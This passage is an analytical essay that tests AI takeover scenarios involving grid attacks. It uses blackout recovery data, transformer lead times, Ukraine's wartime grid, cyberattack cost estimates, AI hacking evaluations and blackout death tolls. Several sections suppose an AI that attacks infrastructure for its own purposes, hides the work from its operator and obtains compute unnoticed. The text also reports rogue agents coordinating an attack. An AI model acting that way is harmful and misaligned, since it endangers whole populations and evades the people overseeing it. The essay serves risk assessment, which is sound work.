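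Before dawn on 15 February, the grid's frequency stayed below a critical level for four minutes and 23 seconds. If it had stayed there for nine minutes, many more power stations would have disconnected automatically, and Texas would probably have lost its whole grid. ERCOT officials said the state had been minutes away from a blackout that could have lasted weeks or months.

Nobody can test that estimate. Spain and Chile both restarted their grids from zero in less than a day, which suggests that Texas would have been unlikely to need months if its equipment had survived the collapse. But both countries had mild weather and power stations that could run. In Texas, the cold that had stopped ordinary power stations could also have stopped the ones needed for a black start. The inquiry recommended further study of this risk, according to Mondaq's *FERC and NERC Issue Critical Report on February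 2021 Freeze*. A delay of a week or more, until the state thawed, seems quite plausible.

The storm also hit the regions next to Texas, but power cuts there were much shorter. FERC's *February 2021 Cold Weather Grid Operations* (2021) gives a total of about five hours of cuts in the region to the north and just over two hours in the region to the east, compared with nearly three consecutive days in Texas. Both neighboring regions belong to the much larger eastern grid and could import power from places with better weather. The Texas grid is mostly separate, so it could import very little.

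MIRI's essay says that the Texas grid "went down for over two weeks in 2021", but the federal inquiry contradicts this. The grid never went down as a whole, and the ordered power cuts lasted nearly three days. FERC's *Final Report February 2021 Freeze Underscores Winterization Recommendations* says that more than 4.5 million people lost power, some for as long as four days. FERC examined the 13 days from 8 to 20 February, which include days when power stations were failing but customers still had electricity. The essay may have repeated a common confusion between how long power stations were failing and how long customers were without power, since American City & County's *Federal report highlights Texas grid failures* also writes of a "two-week crisis" while quoting the four-day figure.

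The essay's figures for 2003 have a similar problem. It says the blackout lasted 29 hours and affected about 50 million people, but 29 hours is how long it took to restore power to all of New York City, and the 50 million people were spread over eight states and Ontario.

Correcting the length of the Texas outage from two weeks to four days does not weaken MIRI's argument that people would never agree to shut down their own infrastructure because even a short outage does too much harm. The same harm in less time means each day was more harmful than the essay implied. The correction matters more to anyone who uses Texas as evidence that a modern grid can stay down for weeks.

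### When equipment needs replacing

Hurricane Maria struck Puerto Rico on 20 September 2017 and brought down power lines all over the island. Crews had to put up tens of thousands of poles and string thousands of miles of wire in mountainous country, and most of the materials arrived by ship. A little over half of customers had power by late December. The last large groups of customers got it back in August 2018, about 11 months after the storm.

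A common way to compare blackouts is by person-hours of outage, meaning the number of people without power multiplied by the hours they lack it. If the average person in Spain and Portugal went without for ten hours, and the average Puerto Rican for 100 days, the totals are roughly

55 million × 10 hours = 0.55 billion person-hours

3.3 million × 2,400 hours = 7.9 billion person-hours

Hurricane Maria affected about a seventeenth as many people but caused around 14 times as much outage. A scenario that says only how many people lose power leaves out the more important number, which is how long they go without it.

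Puerto Rico's recovery was slow partly because of wind damage, but also because the island's power company was bankrupt and waited about six weeks before asking mainland utilities for the help they routinely give one another after storms. Earlier in the month the storm struck, Hurricane Irma had cut off about 4.4 million customers of Florida's largest utility, which restored power to nearly all of them within ten days. The damage in Florida was less complete, but the company could also replace poles and wires quickly because it had money, stocks of parts, and thousands of workers from other states.

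Large transformers are much harder to replace, partly because almost every one is close to a custom order. They raise voltage for long-distance transmission and lower it again near customers. Pereira (2026), in *Innovation for the Transformer Supply Chain*, notes that manufacturers build an average of only about 1.3 units of each design, that the biggest weigh around 400 tons, and that few American factories make large ones.

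Waiting times for large transformers have grown a great deal in the past five years. Before the pandemic, delivery typically took 7 to 14 months, according to Fayyaz's *24+ Month Lead Times* (2026). In a 2024 draft report, *Addressing the Critical Shortage of Power Transformers*, the US National Infrastructure Advisory Council, which advises the president, found waits of two to four years. One American factory quoted five years. In mid-2025, the average wait was 128 weeks for power transformers and 144 weeks for the kind that connect power stations to the grid, according to EEPower's *Transformer Supply Chain Woes Persist as Energy Demand Grows*.

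In May 2026, pv magazine (2026) reported waits of up to four years for the largest American transformer orders, partly because data centre operators are competing with power companies for production slots. Rystad Energy's *Grid Equipment Market Outlook* gives lower figures of more than one year for most power transformers and more than two for the largest. These sources mix averages with worst cases and cover different markets. Two to three years seems a fair estimate for an ordinary order of a large unit, with four years at the upper end. Rystad Energy also expects a lot of new factory capacity in 2026, which may shorten waits.

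The wait for a large transformer is now two or three years, but much of that is time in a queue, and a government could move an emergency order to the front. A single urgent replacement would probably take closer to the pre-pandemic wait of 7 to 14 months. Losing a transformer also doesn't always cut off customers, because operators can often send power by another route.

Giving replacement transformers priority over other orders stops helping when the losses exceed what the factories can make. Suppose, as an invented example, that the factories supplying a country can build 500 large transformers a year. Replacing 50 would use a tenth of a year's output and slightly delay other buyers' orders. Replacing 1,000 would take two years even if the factories made nothing else.

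Spare transformers can fill some of this gap. Since 2006, many American utilities have belonged to a sharing programme called STEP. Each member must keep a certain number of spares and sell them to another member if a terrorist attack destroys a substation and the president declares an emergency. A private company, Grid Assurance, stores spares for subscribing utilities. In 2012, the Department of Homeland Security tested a set of lighter emergency transformers by trucking them from St Louis to Houston, where crews had them working in less than a week. Congress later asked the Department of Energy to plan a national reserve, but in 2017 the department recommended relying on the industry's own programmes.

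These programmes are better suited to replacing a handful of transformers than hundreds. Designs vary so much that a spare that suits one substation may be useless at another. Moving the heaviest units is slow and requires careful planning and special rail cars or trailers. Idle spares are also expensive, especially while other customers are waiting years for new transformers, so utilities have little reason to hold many more than they expect to need.

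### An attacker who does not stop

The recovery times for Spain, Chile and Texas show how fast engineers can restore power when nobody is undoing their repairs. Unlike a storm or a faulty protection system, an AI that wanted a country to stay dark might keep attacking. This is the best objection to using the historical record as reassurance.

How much a persistent attacker could keep out of action depends on how long repairs take. If attackers disable *a* pieces of equipment a month, and each takes *T* months to return to service, then the number out of service settles at about

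*N* = *a* × *T*

Suppose an attacker disables ten pieces of equipment a month. If operators can switch each one back on within a day, an average of only about a third of a piece is out at any time. If repairs take three months, the average rises to 30. If each piece needs a new transformer with a 30-month wait, it reaches 300 after two and a half years. So the objection is much stronger when attackers can destroy equipment than when they can only switch it off.

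The formula treats each loss separately, but losses on a grid can sometimes combine to do more harm. An attacker who could collapse a whole national grid every day would keep it dark most of the time without damaging any equipment. But each attack would give engineers another chance to find out how the attacker was getting in, and the engineers could disconnect affected computers and run more of the system by hand. No public case shows which side would win, since the blackouts that hackers caused in Ukraine ended within hours and the hackers did not repeat them day after day.

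Russia's bombing of the Ukrainian grid, which began on a large scale in October 2022, is the closest public evidence on how a grid recovers under sustained attack. On 23 November that year, a wave of missiles left about 12 million customers without power and cut off all the nuclear plants that Ukraine still controlled. Two days later, the number without power had fallen to about 6 million, according to President Zelensky. By the following spring, Ukraine was exporting small amounts of electricity again.

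Russian strikes did cumulative damage to Ukraine's power system. In the spring of 2024, they knocked out about 9 gigawatts of generating capacity, roughly half of Ukraine's peak winter demand, and much of the country had scheduled power cuts lasting many hours a day that summer. By January 2026, the government said the country needed about 18 gigawatts but could supply only about 11. It declared an energy emergency during severe frost.

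Repeated attacks on Kyiv that month undid repairs, a problem that storms don't cause. On 9 January, an attack cut off heating to about 6,000 apartment buildings, roughly half of those in the city. Crews restored heating to most of them, but on 20 January another attack cut it off in more than 5,000 buildings, most of which had only just got it back.

After more than three years of bombing, most Ukrainians still had electricity for part of most days, and factories, hospitals and the government continued to work. But supply had not returned to normal, and the shortages would have counted as a national crisis almost anywhere else. A scenario in which a long campaign leaves a country with rationed and unreliable electricity is therefore realistic, but Ukraine's experience does not support one in which the first wave of attacks permanently cuts off everyone's power.

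Ukraine had several advantages that another country might lack. It inherited a grid built for much heavier Soviet-era industry, and demand fell sharply after the invasion, so it had a lot of spare capacity. Its air defences shot down many of the missiles and drones. Three weeks after the invasion began, it connected its grid to the rest of Europe's, and it later imported up to about 2 gigawatts at a time. Allies sent transformers and generators, and Lithuania supplied the parts of an entire disused power station. If an AI attacked many countries at once, they would have much less to spare for each other.

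On the other hand, Russia had weapons that an intruder in a computer network does not. It fired thousands of missiles and drones, sometimes hundreds in one night, and many carried enough explosive to wreck heavy machinery. Even so, it did not keep all of Ukraine dark for more than a short time. An AI working only through computers would need to do similar damage without explosives, at far more sites than the one enrichment plant where Stuxnet destroyed centrifuges. If it had its own missiles and drones, or could persuade an army to fire theirs, it would already have much of the physical power that the blackout was supposed to help it gain.

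A power grid can stay down for years if the people repairing it cannot get supplies. Gaza went more than two years with almost no grid electricity after October 2023, when Israel stopped supplying power and the territory's only power station ran out of fuel. Bombing also destroyed much of the local network. Gaza's engineers knew how to make repairs, but they could not bring in enough fuel, equipment or outside help while Israel controlled what crossed the border. To keep a country's grid down for years, an AI would need similar control over the country's supplies and would have to maintain it against everyone trying to restore power.

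## How large a catastrophic grid attack would be, and what AI changes

Keeping a country without power for years would require control over its supplies, but a blackout of a week or two could still be catastrophic. In July 2026, Matthew van der Merwe of GovAI chose $100 billion as a level of damage and estimated that a US blackout would have to leave about 100 million people without electricity for roughly a week to cause it. That is about 10,000 times more disruption than any recorded cyberattack on a grid has caused.

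Van der Merwe finds no single narrow technical obstacle that prevents a catastrophic grid attack, and concludes that attackers are limited mainly by operational capacity. If attackers lacked only one piece of knowledge, the first AI model that could supply it could suddenly make a catastrophe possible. A shortage of operational capacity is more likely to shrink step by step, as AI gets better at one kind of work after another, although the steps may come quickly.

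### The gap in person-hours

Person-hours of outage make it possible to check the factor of 10,000. GovAI's scenario comes to

100 million people × 168 hours = 16.8 billion person-hours

The 2015 attack on Ukraine's grid cut off about 225,000 customers for up to six hours. A customer is an account, usually a household or a business, so the number of people was larger. Assuming 2.5 people per customer, about 560,000 people lost power. If all of them waited the full six hours, the total was about 3.4 million person-hours. If the average was three hours, it was about 1.7 million. The ratios are

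16.8 billion ÷ 3.4 million ≈ 5,000

16.8 billion ÷ 1.7 million ≈ 10,000

Some accounts of the Ukrainian attack give a similar number as a count of people. *Lights Out* (Johansmeyer, 2025) reports that 230,000 people lost power for one to six hours, which would put the ratio between 12,000 and 73,000. GovAI's "four orders of magnitude" is a fair summary of most of this range.

Storms and accidents have come much closer. By the same measure, the blackout in GovAI's scenario would be about 30 times as large as the one in Spain and Portugal in 2025, but only about twice as large as the one Hurricane Maria caused in Puerto Rico. Johansmeyer cites a study that found 34 major blackouts worldwide lasting more than 100 hours between 1965 and 2015, most of them caused by natural disasters. A week without power is therefore rare but has precedents. GovAI's scenario is unusual because 100 million people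 lose power at once.

A catastrophic grid attack would also be the most expensive cyber incident on record. According to Johansmeyer, no cyber incident has cost more than $40 billion, and the last one of about that size was in 2004.

### An insurers' stress test

Insurers had already studied a blackout of similar size. Lloyd’s' *Business Blackout* (2015), which the London insurance market produced with the University of Cambridge's Centre for Risk Studies, describes a cyberattack that cuts off 93 million people in 15 US states and Washington DC. Half of them have power again after three days in the mildest version, and some areas wait up to two weeks. The researchers also modelled two worse versions:

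| Version | Until 90% have power | Average time without power | Direct losses | Loss to the US economy over five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 2 weeks | 3.8 days | $61 billion | $243 billion |
| Longer | 3 weeks | 8.1 days | $130 billion | $544 billion |
| Extreme | 4 weeks | 13.8 days | $223 billion | $1,024 billion |

The trillion-dollar figure is the worst case of a stress test, in which a company assumes that something extreme has happened and checks whether it could pay the resulting bills. People often quote it as a forecast, but Lloyd's (2015) said when the study came out that "Scenarios are not predictions". It called the attack unlikely, but likely enough to fall within the one-in-200-year events that insurers have to be able to survive. The eleven years since then hardly test that judgement, because if the annual risk were exactly one in 200, there would be a 95% chance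 of getting through them without such an attack.

The two studies disagree about how much a blackout costs. In Lloyd's standard version, the average person lacks power for 3.78 days, so the total is

93 million people × 3.78 days × 24 hours ≈ 8.4 billion person-hours

The Lloyd's blackout is half the size of GovAI's but costs more than twice as much, which works out at about $29 per person-hour, compared with about $6 for GovAI's.

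Much of the disagreement seems to be about which losses to count. The direct losses in Lloyd's estimate, meaning the business that companies and households lose while the power is off, come to about $7 per person-hour, close to GovAI's figure. The $243 billion comes from a model of the whole economy over five years. For that model, the researchers assumed that exports from the blacked-out area stop, its consumption and labour productivity fall by half, and confidence falls across the country.

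Johansmeyer, who spent much of his career in insurance, thinks Lloyd's total is far too high. The 2003 blackout in North America affected about 50 million people and cost less than $10 billion, and he cannot see why roughly doubling the number of people would multiply the cost by more than 24. This objection leaves out how long the power is off. Most people in 2003 had electricity again within about a day. Scaling up the 2003 cost for both the number of people and the time gives

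$10 billion × (93 ÷ 50) × 3.8 ≈ $70 billion

which is slightly more than Lloyd's estimate of direct losses. So the 2003 blackout supports the $61 billion and gives no support to the $243 billion. Johansmeyer's doubts about the larger figure are reasonable, especially since people in Chile made up nearly half of their lost spending within four days of that country's own blackout in February 2025. But shoppers would find it harder to catch up after two weeks, and no comparable blackout has hit a large, rich economy.

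He also disputes that a long blackout would lead to riots. In Lloyd's scenario, looting grows worse as food and water run short, and by the second week many people stay indoors after dark. Johansmeyer points to Hurricane Ida, which left more than a million households in Louisiana without power for over a week in the heat of August 2021. More than 80 people died from the storm and its effects, but there was no civil unrest. There was none during the 2003 blackout either. The main exception is New York in 1977, where a 25-hour blackout set off riots that may have caused 80% of the economic damage. Hurricanes are good evidence that people usually behave well during blackouts, but they are less useful for predicting what would happen if a blackout covered so many states that few others could send help.

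Lloyd's scenario includes many deaths unrelated to crime. Heat kills people in nursing homes, hospital generators fail, and 10,000 people need treatment after an accident at a chemical plant contaminates a local water supply. The port closures and supply shortages affect companies far outside the blackout. Insurers would cover only about a tenth of the loss.

Even so, the US economy returns to its earlier path before the end of the third year in all three versions. This is a costly disaster rather than a takeover, because the same government and companies still run the country afterwards.

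The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, similarly estimates that power might be off for days in most places and up to several weeks in others. The agreement is mildly reassuring, but nobody has data from a real attack of this size, so all these estimates depend on judgements about how quickly engineers could repair deliberate damage.

### Why $10 billion is easier

Van der Merwe considers a $10 billion attack qualitatively easier than a $100 billion one. At $6 per person-hour without power, $10 billion is about 1.7 billion person-hours, equivalent to 70 million people losing power for a day or 10 million for a week. The 2003 blackout, which began by accident, was roughly that large.

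Duration probably explains much of the difference. A large grid often needs about a day to restart even when its equipment is undamaged, but a week-long blackout across a third of the country requires something engineers cannot quickly undo. A $10 billion attack would be easier, but it would still be 500 to 1,000 times as disruptive as the one in Ukraine.

This distinction matters for AI companies, which often commit to extra safeguards if tests show that a model has reached a dangerous ability. GovAI's report concludes that the ability to carry out a $100 billion attack would be a poor trigger for expensive safeguards designed around that attack, partly because such a model would probably pose greater dangers in other fields. The strongest states may already be able to carry out such an attack, and fear of retaliation holds them back more than a lack of skill. A threshold of $10 billion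 may be more useful, because a model would presumably cross it earlier, while there was still time to respond.

### How experts estimate AI's contribution

Nobody can run an experiment in which some hackers attack a country with AI and others without it. Researchers instead ask experts to estimate the difference. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, did this for nine kinds of cyberattack, one of which is the disruption of infrastructure by a highly capable group. They describe each with four quantities:

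expected yearly harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

They first estimate these quantities for attackers who use little or no AI, drawing on records of past attacks and the advice of experts. The experts then look at tasks from two standard tests of AI hacking ability and estimate how each quantity would change if AI could perform them. For one of the nine attacks, nine cybersecurity experts made separate estimates, discussed their disagreements, and estimated again. A computer then repeatedly drew random values from the experts' ranges to find how uncertain the total was.

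Murray and colleagues found that the AI systems available during the study increased the expected harm in seven of the nine cases. The increase would be much greater if AI could reliably do everything in the two tests. None of the four quantities accounted for most of the increase, and neither beginners nor experts consistently benefited more from AI. This fits GovAI's finding that attackers have no single bottleneck.

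Because the formula multiplies four quantities, small changes in each can produce a large change in the result. If AI raised each quantity by half, to use an invented figure, the expected harm would be 1.5⁴, or about five times, as high. But errors multiply in the same way. If each estimate could be wrong by a factor of two, the total could be 16 times too high or too low.

The specialists disagreed most about the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the amount of damage, which have no upper limit. They disagreed less about the chances of success, which cannot exceed 100%. Their disagreement also grew as the tasks became harder. For the other attacks, Murray and colleagues used language models to simulate experts. The models' estimates of the chances of success were similar to those of the human specialists, but their estimates of the other quantities were often lower, and they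 expressed less uncertainty. If the human specialists were right, the results probably understate the danger.

Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers, which are more useful for showing where experts disagree. AI has improved a great deal since their study, so the estimates for AI that can pass both tests may now be closer to reality than those for the AI of 2025. But even a perfect score on a set of hacking exercises would not show that an AI could coordinate a large operation, the ability GovAI considers scarce.

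### AI in real attacks

On 19 August 2026, five US agencies warned that hackers were using AI-generated tools against the controllers that run pumps, valves and other machinery. The NSA (2026), the American signals intelligence agency, described the activity as targeted reconnaissance and capability development. It involved the energy, water, chemicals, food, manufacturing and commercial buildings sectors. The agencies said attacks on poorly protected controllers could stop industrial processes, damage equipment and cause accidents.

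The Record's *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools* reports that the agencies called this an "active threat" and an "evolution" in the hackers' capabilities. But most of the activity was exploration and testing, and the Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI distinguishes it from confirmed destructive attacks. The warning is strong evidence that attackers find AI useful for preparing to disrupt industrial equipment, but much weaker evidence of how far they could get.

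Several experts say in *AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack* (Sabin, 2026) that AI saves hackers time and money and makes up for some of the expertise they lack, but is not fundamentally changing how they break in. Attackers used to have to spend a long time learning about specialised industrial equipment.

Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) reports that someone broke into nine government bodies in Mexico between December 2025 and February 2026, relying on AI models from Anthropic and OpenAI for much of the technical work. One victim was Monterrey's water utility. The attacker was looking for data to steal until it emerged that the utility's network was also connected to its industrial equipment, which the AI identified as valuable. There is no evidence that the attacker reached the plant's controls.

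The attacker apparently had not planned to interfere with a water plant, but AI helped turn a data theft into an attempt to do so. If this becomes common, many more criminals may try to reach industrial equipment, including people who would not otherwise have thought of it or known where to begin. Yet the attempt failed at the stage where Help Net Security thinks industrial plants have been safest, because knowing how to do serious damage takes years of experience in an industry. The important question is how much of that experience AI can now replace.

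### What the tests measured

At the beginning of 2026, AI did not seem to change very much. TechInformed's *AI still can’t run reliable end-to-end cyberattacks without humans* summarises the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which found that AI was useful for parts of a cyberattack but could not reliably carry out a long one alone. Later tests have made that finding partly out of date.

The UK government's AI Security Institute tested seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on two simulated attacks, a 32-step attack on a company's office network and a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. The institute's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports that the models got further with more computing power. Each tenfold increase added about the same amount of progress, with no sign of levelling off. An attacker with money could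 therefore get more out of a model without waiting for a better one, though each further gain would cost ten times as much as the last.

In October, the cybersecurity company Frenos published a test of ten models' ability to plan attacks on industrial systems. The models received information about possible targets and had to work out a complete plan for reaching a given objective. Sabin (2026) reports in *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems* that three models succeeded in roughly 90% of attempts. The rest did much worse, including three that Frenos also regarded as among the most advanced, which succeeded in only 18% to 32% of attempts. Among the models whose weights anyone can download and run, the best foreign one succeeded in 36% of attempts and the best American one in 5%.

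The models only wrote plans, and none of them touched a live plant. Frenos sells protection against such attacks, so it gains when they look imminent. It also did not name the models, which makes the results hard for others to check. But the company gave the models only a simple set-up, and its co-founder thinks better tools would have raised their scores. Scores varied widely between advanced models, so it is risky to judge the field by any one of them. For now, the gap between the best models and the downloadable ones gives defenders some time, because the companies that run the best models can watch for misuse and block it.

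A week earlier, Booz Allen, a consulting firm that works mainly for the US government and also sells cybersecurity, had tested AI models on physical industrial equipment in an isolated laboratory. *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026) reports that the models met every objective in eight scenarios. They had not seen the systems before, but they worked around obstacles and moved physical equipment within minutes.

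This result weakens the claim that AI lacks the know-how to affect machinery. It also makes the Mexican case less reassuring, because the attacker there used models at least eight months older. But moving equipment in a laboratory is much easier than causing a week-long blackout, and GovAI's scenario requires far more than a repeat of Stuxnet.

### Whether AI supplies the missing capacity

AI seems to be adding to some parts of operational capacity faster than others. The evidence of progress is strongest for expert knowledge. It is nearly as strong for labour, because anyone who can pay for the computers can run many copies of a capable model. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Is Assisting Cyberattacks* also discusses the attack by rogue OpenAI agents on the AI platform Hugging Face, in which large groups of agents coordinated with one another unprompted.

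Reliability across a large operation is harder to judge. Suppose an operation requires 20 independent tasks, and an AI succeeds at each 90% of the time. The chance that they all succeed is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. If the AI can retry each failed task once with the same chance of success, its success rate per task rises to 99%, and the chance that the whole operation works rises to about 82%. In a real attack, however, a failed attempt may alert defenders, who can then make the second try much harder. Several tasks may also fail for the same reason. The outcome is very sensitive to these details, and no public test has measured them at the scale of a national grid.

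A catastrophic attack would also have to keep the power off. Johansmeyer argues that people can usually undo the effects of cyberattacks quickly, so a blackout caused by one would be unlikely to last a week. In *The End of the Gray Zone?*, Bahrami, Chang and colleagues (2026) argue against relying on this. They think AI could remove the difficulty of coordinating many attacks and could work faster than defenders recover. The blackout would then last even if each attack's damage were easy to reverse, because new damage would keep replacing it.

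Both arguments fit the earlier formula for an attacker who does not stop. Suppose AI let attackers disable ten times as much equipment a month. The amount out of service would rise tenfold if repairs took as long as before, but it would not rise if operators used AI to find and fix the problems in a tenth of the time. Johansmeyer's evidence comes from a period when people had to carry out the attacks, so it cannot show that the rate will stay low. But Bahrami and colleagues' argument depends on defenders speeding up much less than attackers.

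AI can speed up some repairs far more than others. It could help operators identify, clean and restart the computers an intruder has reached, but it cannot do much to speed up the delivery of a large transformer.

### Defenders have AI as well

Defenders also have some advantages. They can test their own systems openly and with full documentation, and they have help from AI companies whose most powerful models attackers may not be able to use freely. According to S&P Global, an American executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a central channel for infrastructure operators, the government and AI companies to deal with weaknesses before anyone exploits them. The order also told federal agencies to help local utilities, rural hospitals and community banks get AI security tools. Experts interviewed for *How AI Is Transforming OT Security, Critical Infrastructure Threats* (Alspach, 2026) agreed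 that AI was making specialised industrial systems much easier to attack, but said it was also giving defenders abilities they had never had before.

Defenders also have to fix the weaknesses they find. An office computer can install a security update overnight, but a water plant may have to stop a pump to install one. Sabin reports that many operators are short of staff and money, and that testing or upgrading their equipment can interrupt service. If AI found a thousand weaknesses tomorrow, an attacker could start using them at once, while a small utility might need years to fix them all. This delay is probably the attackers' biggest advantage over the next few years. It should shrink as operators replace old equipment, if the new equipment is better protected.

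The grid is also growing to supply AI data centres. Alexander Fitzsimmons, a senior official at the US Department of Energy, said this gives adversaries more places to attack (McDonnell, 2026, *US grid grows more vulnerable to cyberattacks*). When the article was published, the US had avoided a large-scale breach of its grid.

Stored water, manual controls and trained crews kept most past attacks short, and they work regardless of who is ahead in software. They help less against many simultaneous attacks, because a utility that can send a crew to one site may not have enough people for twenty. AI that can act in many places at once makes such a shortage more likely, and hiring and training more engineers is slow.

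All of this concerns people who use AI as a tool. An AI that attacked a grid for its own purposes would not have to recruit specialists or trust them to keep quiet. But it would have to hide the work from the company running it and obtain a great deal of computing power without anyone noticing. The $100 billion attack may therefore be easier to organise for such an AI than for a criminal gang, but harder than for a government that can plan in secret for years on its own computers.

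A realistic exercise could narrow the uncertainty considerably. AI attackers would try to keep a test grid down for days while trained operators used their own AI to try to restore it. The results from AISI, Frenos and Booz Allen cover completed steps, successful plans and objectives reached, and a model could do well on all of these without being able to keep a grid down overnight.

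## Whether infrastructure collapse could kill or disempower everyone

If an attacker kept a large grid down for weeks, people would die. But takeover scenarios often assume that nearly everyone would die, or that the survivors would permanently lose control of their future. Researchers have measured how many deaths past blackouts caused, though those blackouts were far smaller or shorter than the ones in the scenarios.

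### How many people blackouts have killed

Officials usually attribute a death to a blackout only if a doctor or coroner has recorded the connection. Researchers instead estimate *excess deaths*, the number of people who died in the period minus the number who would normally have died. This method counts a man with heart disease whose death certificate doesn't mention that his heating was off, but it gives a range of possible totals and doesn't identify which deaths the blackout caused.

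The 2003 blackout officially caused six deaths in New York City, mostly from carbon monoxide poisoning, according to Simply Statistics' *The power of power* (2012). Anderson and Bell, in *Lights Out: Impact of the August 2003 Power Outage*, estimated about 90 excess deaths. Accidental deaths rose by about 122% and other deaths by about 25%. The death rate stayed slightly above normal for the rest of August, so the blackout did not merely bring forward the deaths of people who had a few days to live.

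Texas officially counted 246 deaths from the February 2021 storm, The Texas Tribune (2022) reported. BuzzFeed News had estimated 702 deaths in the worst week alone, with a range of 426 to 978. Ariel Karlinsky, an economist who advised on that estimate, later put the number at 814. According to HPPR's *Texas has an official death count from the 2021 blackout* (2022), the state replied that its figure is a count, whereas Karlinsky's is a statistical exercise. That is true, but a count can still miss deaths. One Texas county's medical examiner changed the recorded cause of death of an 89-year-old woman whose oxygen supply had been off for about 18 hours, but only after a reporter called.

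The cold killed some Texans directly, so the power cuts did not cause all of these deaths. But BuzzFeed News found no similar rise in deaths in neighbouring states, which had the same storm and far shorter power cuts. The blackout therefore probably caused most of the excess deaths, although it would have killed fewer people in mild weather.

The April 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal happened on a mild spring day. *Excess mortality attributable to the 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout* (Konstantinoudis and Riou, 2026) estimated 167 excess deaths in Spain over three days, with a range of 28 to 300. Spain had confirmed seven deaths. The study found no clear excess in Portugal. It also found no clear excess in Spain over the whole week, perhaps because some very frail people died a few days earlier than they otherwise would have. An earlier study, *Exploring all-cause mortality surveillance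 during the Iberian Peninsula power outage* (García-García, León-Gómez and colleagues, 2025), estimated 147 excess deaths in Spain, but its range included zero.

Dividing the deaths by person-hours of outage gives a rough way to compare these blackouts:

| Blackout | Official count | Estimated excess deaths | Person-hours without power | Excess deaths per billion person-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
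| New York City, 2003 | 6 | About 90 | 0.19 billion | 470 |
| Puerto Rico, 2017–18 | 64 at first | 2,975, which the authorities later accepted | 7.9 billion | 380 |
| Texas, 2021 | 246 | 702 or 814 | 0.76 billion | 920 or 1,070 |
| Spain, 2025 | 7 | 167 | 0.48 billion | 350 |

The person-hours are approximate. The New York figure assumes that eight million people lost power for an average of 24 hours. The Texas figure uses a University of Houston survey reported by The Texas Tribune (2021), which found that almost 70% of people on the state's main grid lost power, for an average of 42 hours. That is about 18 million people, four times the federal figure of 4.5 million, which other accounts describe as homes and businesses rather than people. The Puerto Rican deaths include some from the hurricane itself.

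At these rates, GovAI's scenario of 100 million people without power for a week would kill between 6,000 and 18,000 people, far too few to threaten a country's survival. It is unclear whether these rates would hold in a blackout lasting months.

### Why deaths may not keep pace with the hours

There is good reason to fear that the rate would rise. When a blackout begins, a city has water in its tanks, diesel in its hospital generators, and food and medicine on its shelves. In the first day or two, people who depend directly on electricity are in the most danger. In New York City, 7.6% of households include someone who uses electrical medical equipment, according to the NYC Health Department's *How power outages affect health*. As these supplies run out, healthy people come into danger too.

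Water supplies can fail almost at once. Nearly half the Texans in the Houston survey lost water. In New York in 2003, buildings with more than six floors lost the pumps that raise drinking water, according to *Power Outage Preparedness and Concern among Vulnerable New York City Residents*. Petrol stations need electricity to pump fuel, and without fuel the lorries that bring food and the generators that run hospitals eventually stop.

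These failures also make one another worse. BuzzFeed News reported that Texan clinics lost power and sent kidney patients to emergency rooms for the dialysis they had missed. The hospitals were running on emergency power with unreliable water, so they admitted patients more slowly and ambulances had to wait. At times, nobody could answer all the calls. Texan cities normally help one another after a disaster, but this time every city had the same emergency. A nationwide blackout would create that problem on a much larger scale.

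But some things hold the death rate down as a blackout goes on. The frailest people die first, as may have happened in Spain. *Association of Power Outage With Mortality and Hospitalizations* found a similar pattern in Florida nursing homes after Hurricane Irma. Residents of homes that lost power had roughly 25% higher mortality after a week, but only about 10% higher after 30 days. People also adapt by moving in with relatives, boiling water and sharing generators, and engineers restore power to hospitals and pumping stations first.

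Puerto Rico is the best test of the two effects together. The average person there was without power for roughly 100 times as long as the average New Yorker in 2003, yet there were slightly fewer deaths per person-hour without power. This counts against the expectation that a long blackout rapidly becomes deadlier. One possible explanation is that the rest of the United States still had electricity and could send food, fuel and generators, while many islanders could leave. If the mainland had lost power too, the death rate might have been far higher, but no modern country has had a long blackout on that scale.

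### The claim that 90% of Americans would die

The most frequently quoted figure for infrastructure collapse is that a year without power could kill up to 90% of Americans. Woolsey (2015), a former CIA director, repeated it to the US Senate as a warning from the EMP Commission. Congress had created the commission to study electromagnetic pulse (EMP), a burst of energy from a high-altitude nuclear explosion that can damage electronics over a wide area.

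The 90% figure goes back to a hearing on 10 July 2008, transcribed in the House Armed Services Committee's *Threat Posed by Electromagnetic Pulse (EMP) Attack* (2009). Roscoe Bartlett, a congressman from Maryland, described a then-unpublished novel, *One Second After*, in which an EMP attack shuts down infrastructure across the United States and 90% of the population dies within a year. Bartlett asked whether this was realistic. William Graham, the chairman of the EMP commission, replied, "We think that is in the correct range."

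Graham then admitted that nobody had experience of losing the infrastructure of a country with 300 million people. He reasoned that most Americans no longer produce their own food, and that the country could probably support about 30 million people, or 10% of its population, as a basically rural economy. The number therefore came from a novelist, and Graham, an expert, agreed with it on the basis of a one-line estimate.

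People connected with the commission have given very different figures for the death toll. Power Magazine reports that Woolsey told senators there were two estimates, two-thirds or 90%. *Millions of Americans Could Die*, in The National Interest, quotes another commissioner, Lowell Wood, who gave the commission's estimate as "tens of millions, perhaps a great deal more" but also said that most Americans would die. It would be odd for a single calculation to produce figures ranging from tens of millions to about 300 million.

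Graham's estimate of what a rural economy could support looks too low. The United States had about 31 million people in 1860. By 1900 it had 76 million, it exported food, and hardly any of its farms had electricity. American land can therefore feed far more than 30 million people without a grid. In Graham's defence, farmers in 1900 had horses, hand tools and the skill to use them, and steam trains took their crops to the cities. Americans today would have to relearn how to farm and move food this way while they were hungry.

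Whether they survived the first months would depend on existing stocks of food. At the hearing, Graham agreed that an average city has about three days' supply. The countryside has much more. The US Department of Agriculture has recently counted around 12 billion bushels of maize in storage each December, which is about 300 million tonnes. At 250 kilograms per person a year, 330 million people would need

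330 million × 0.25 tonnes ≈ 83 million tonnes

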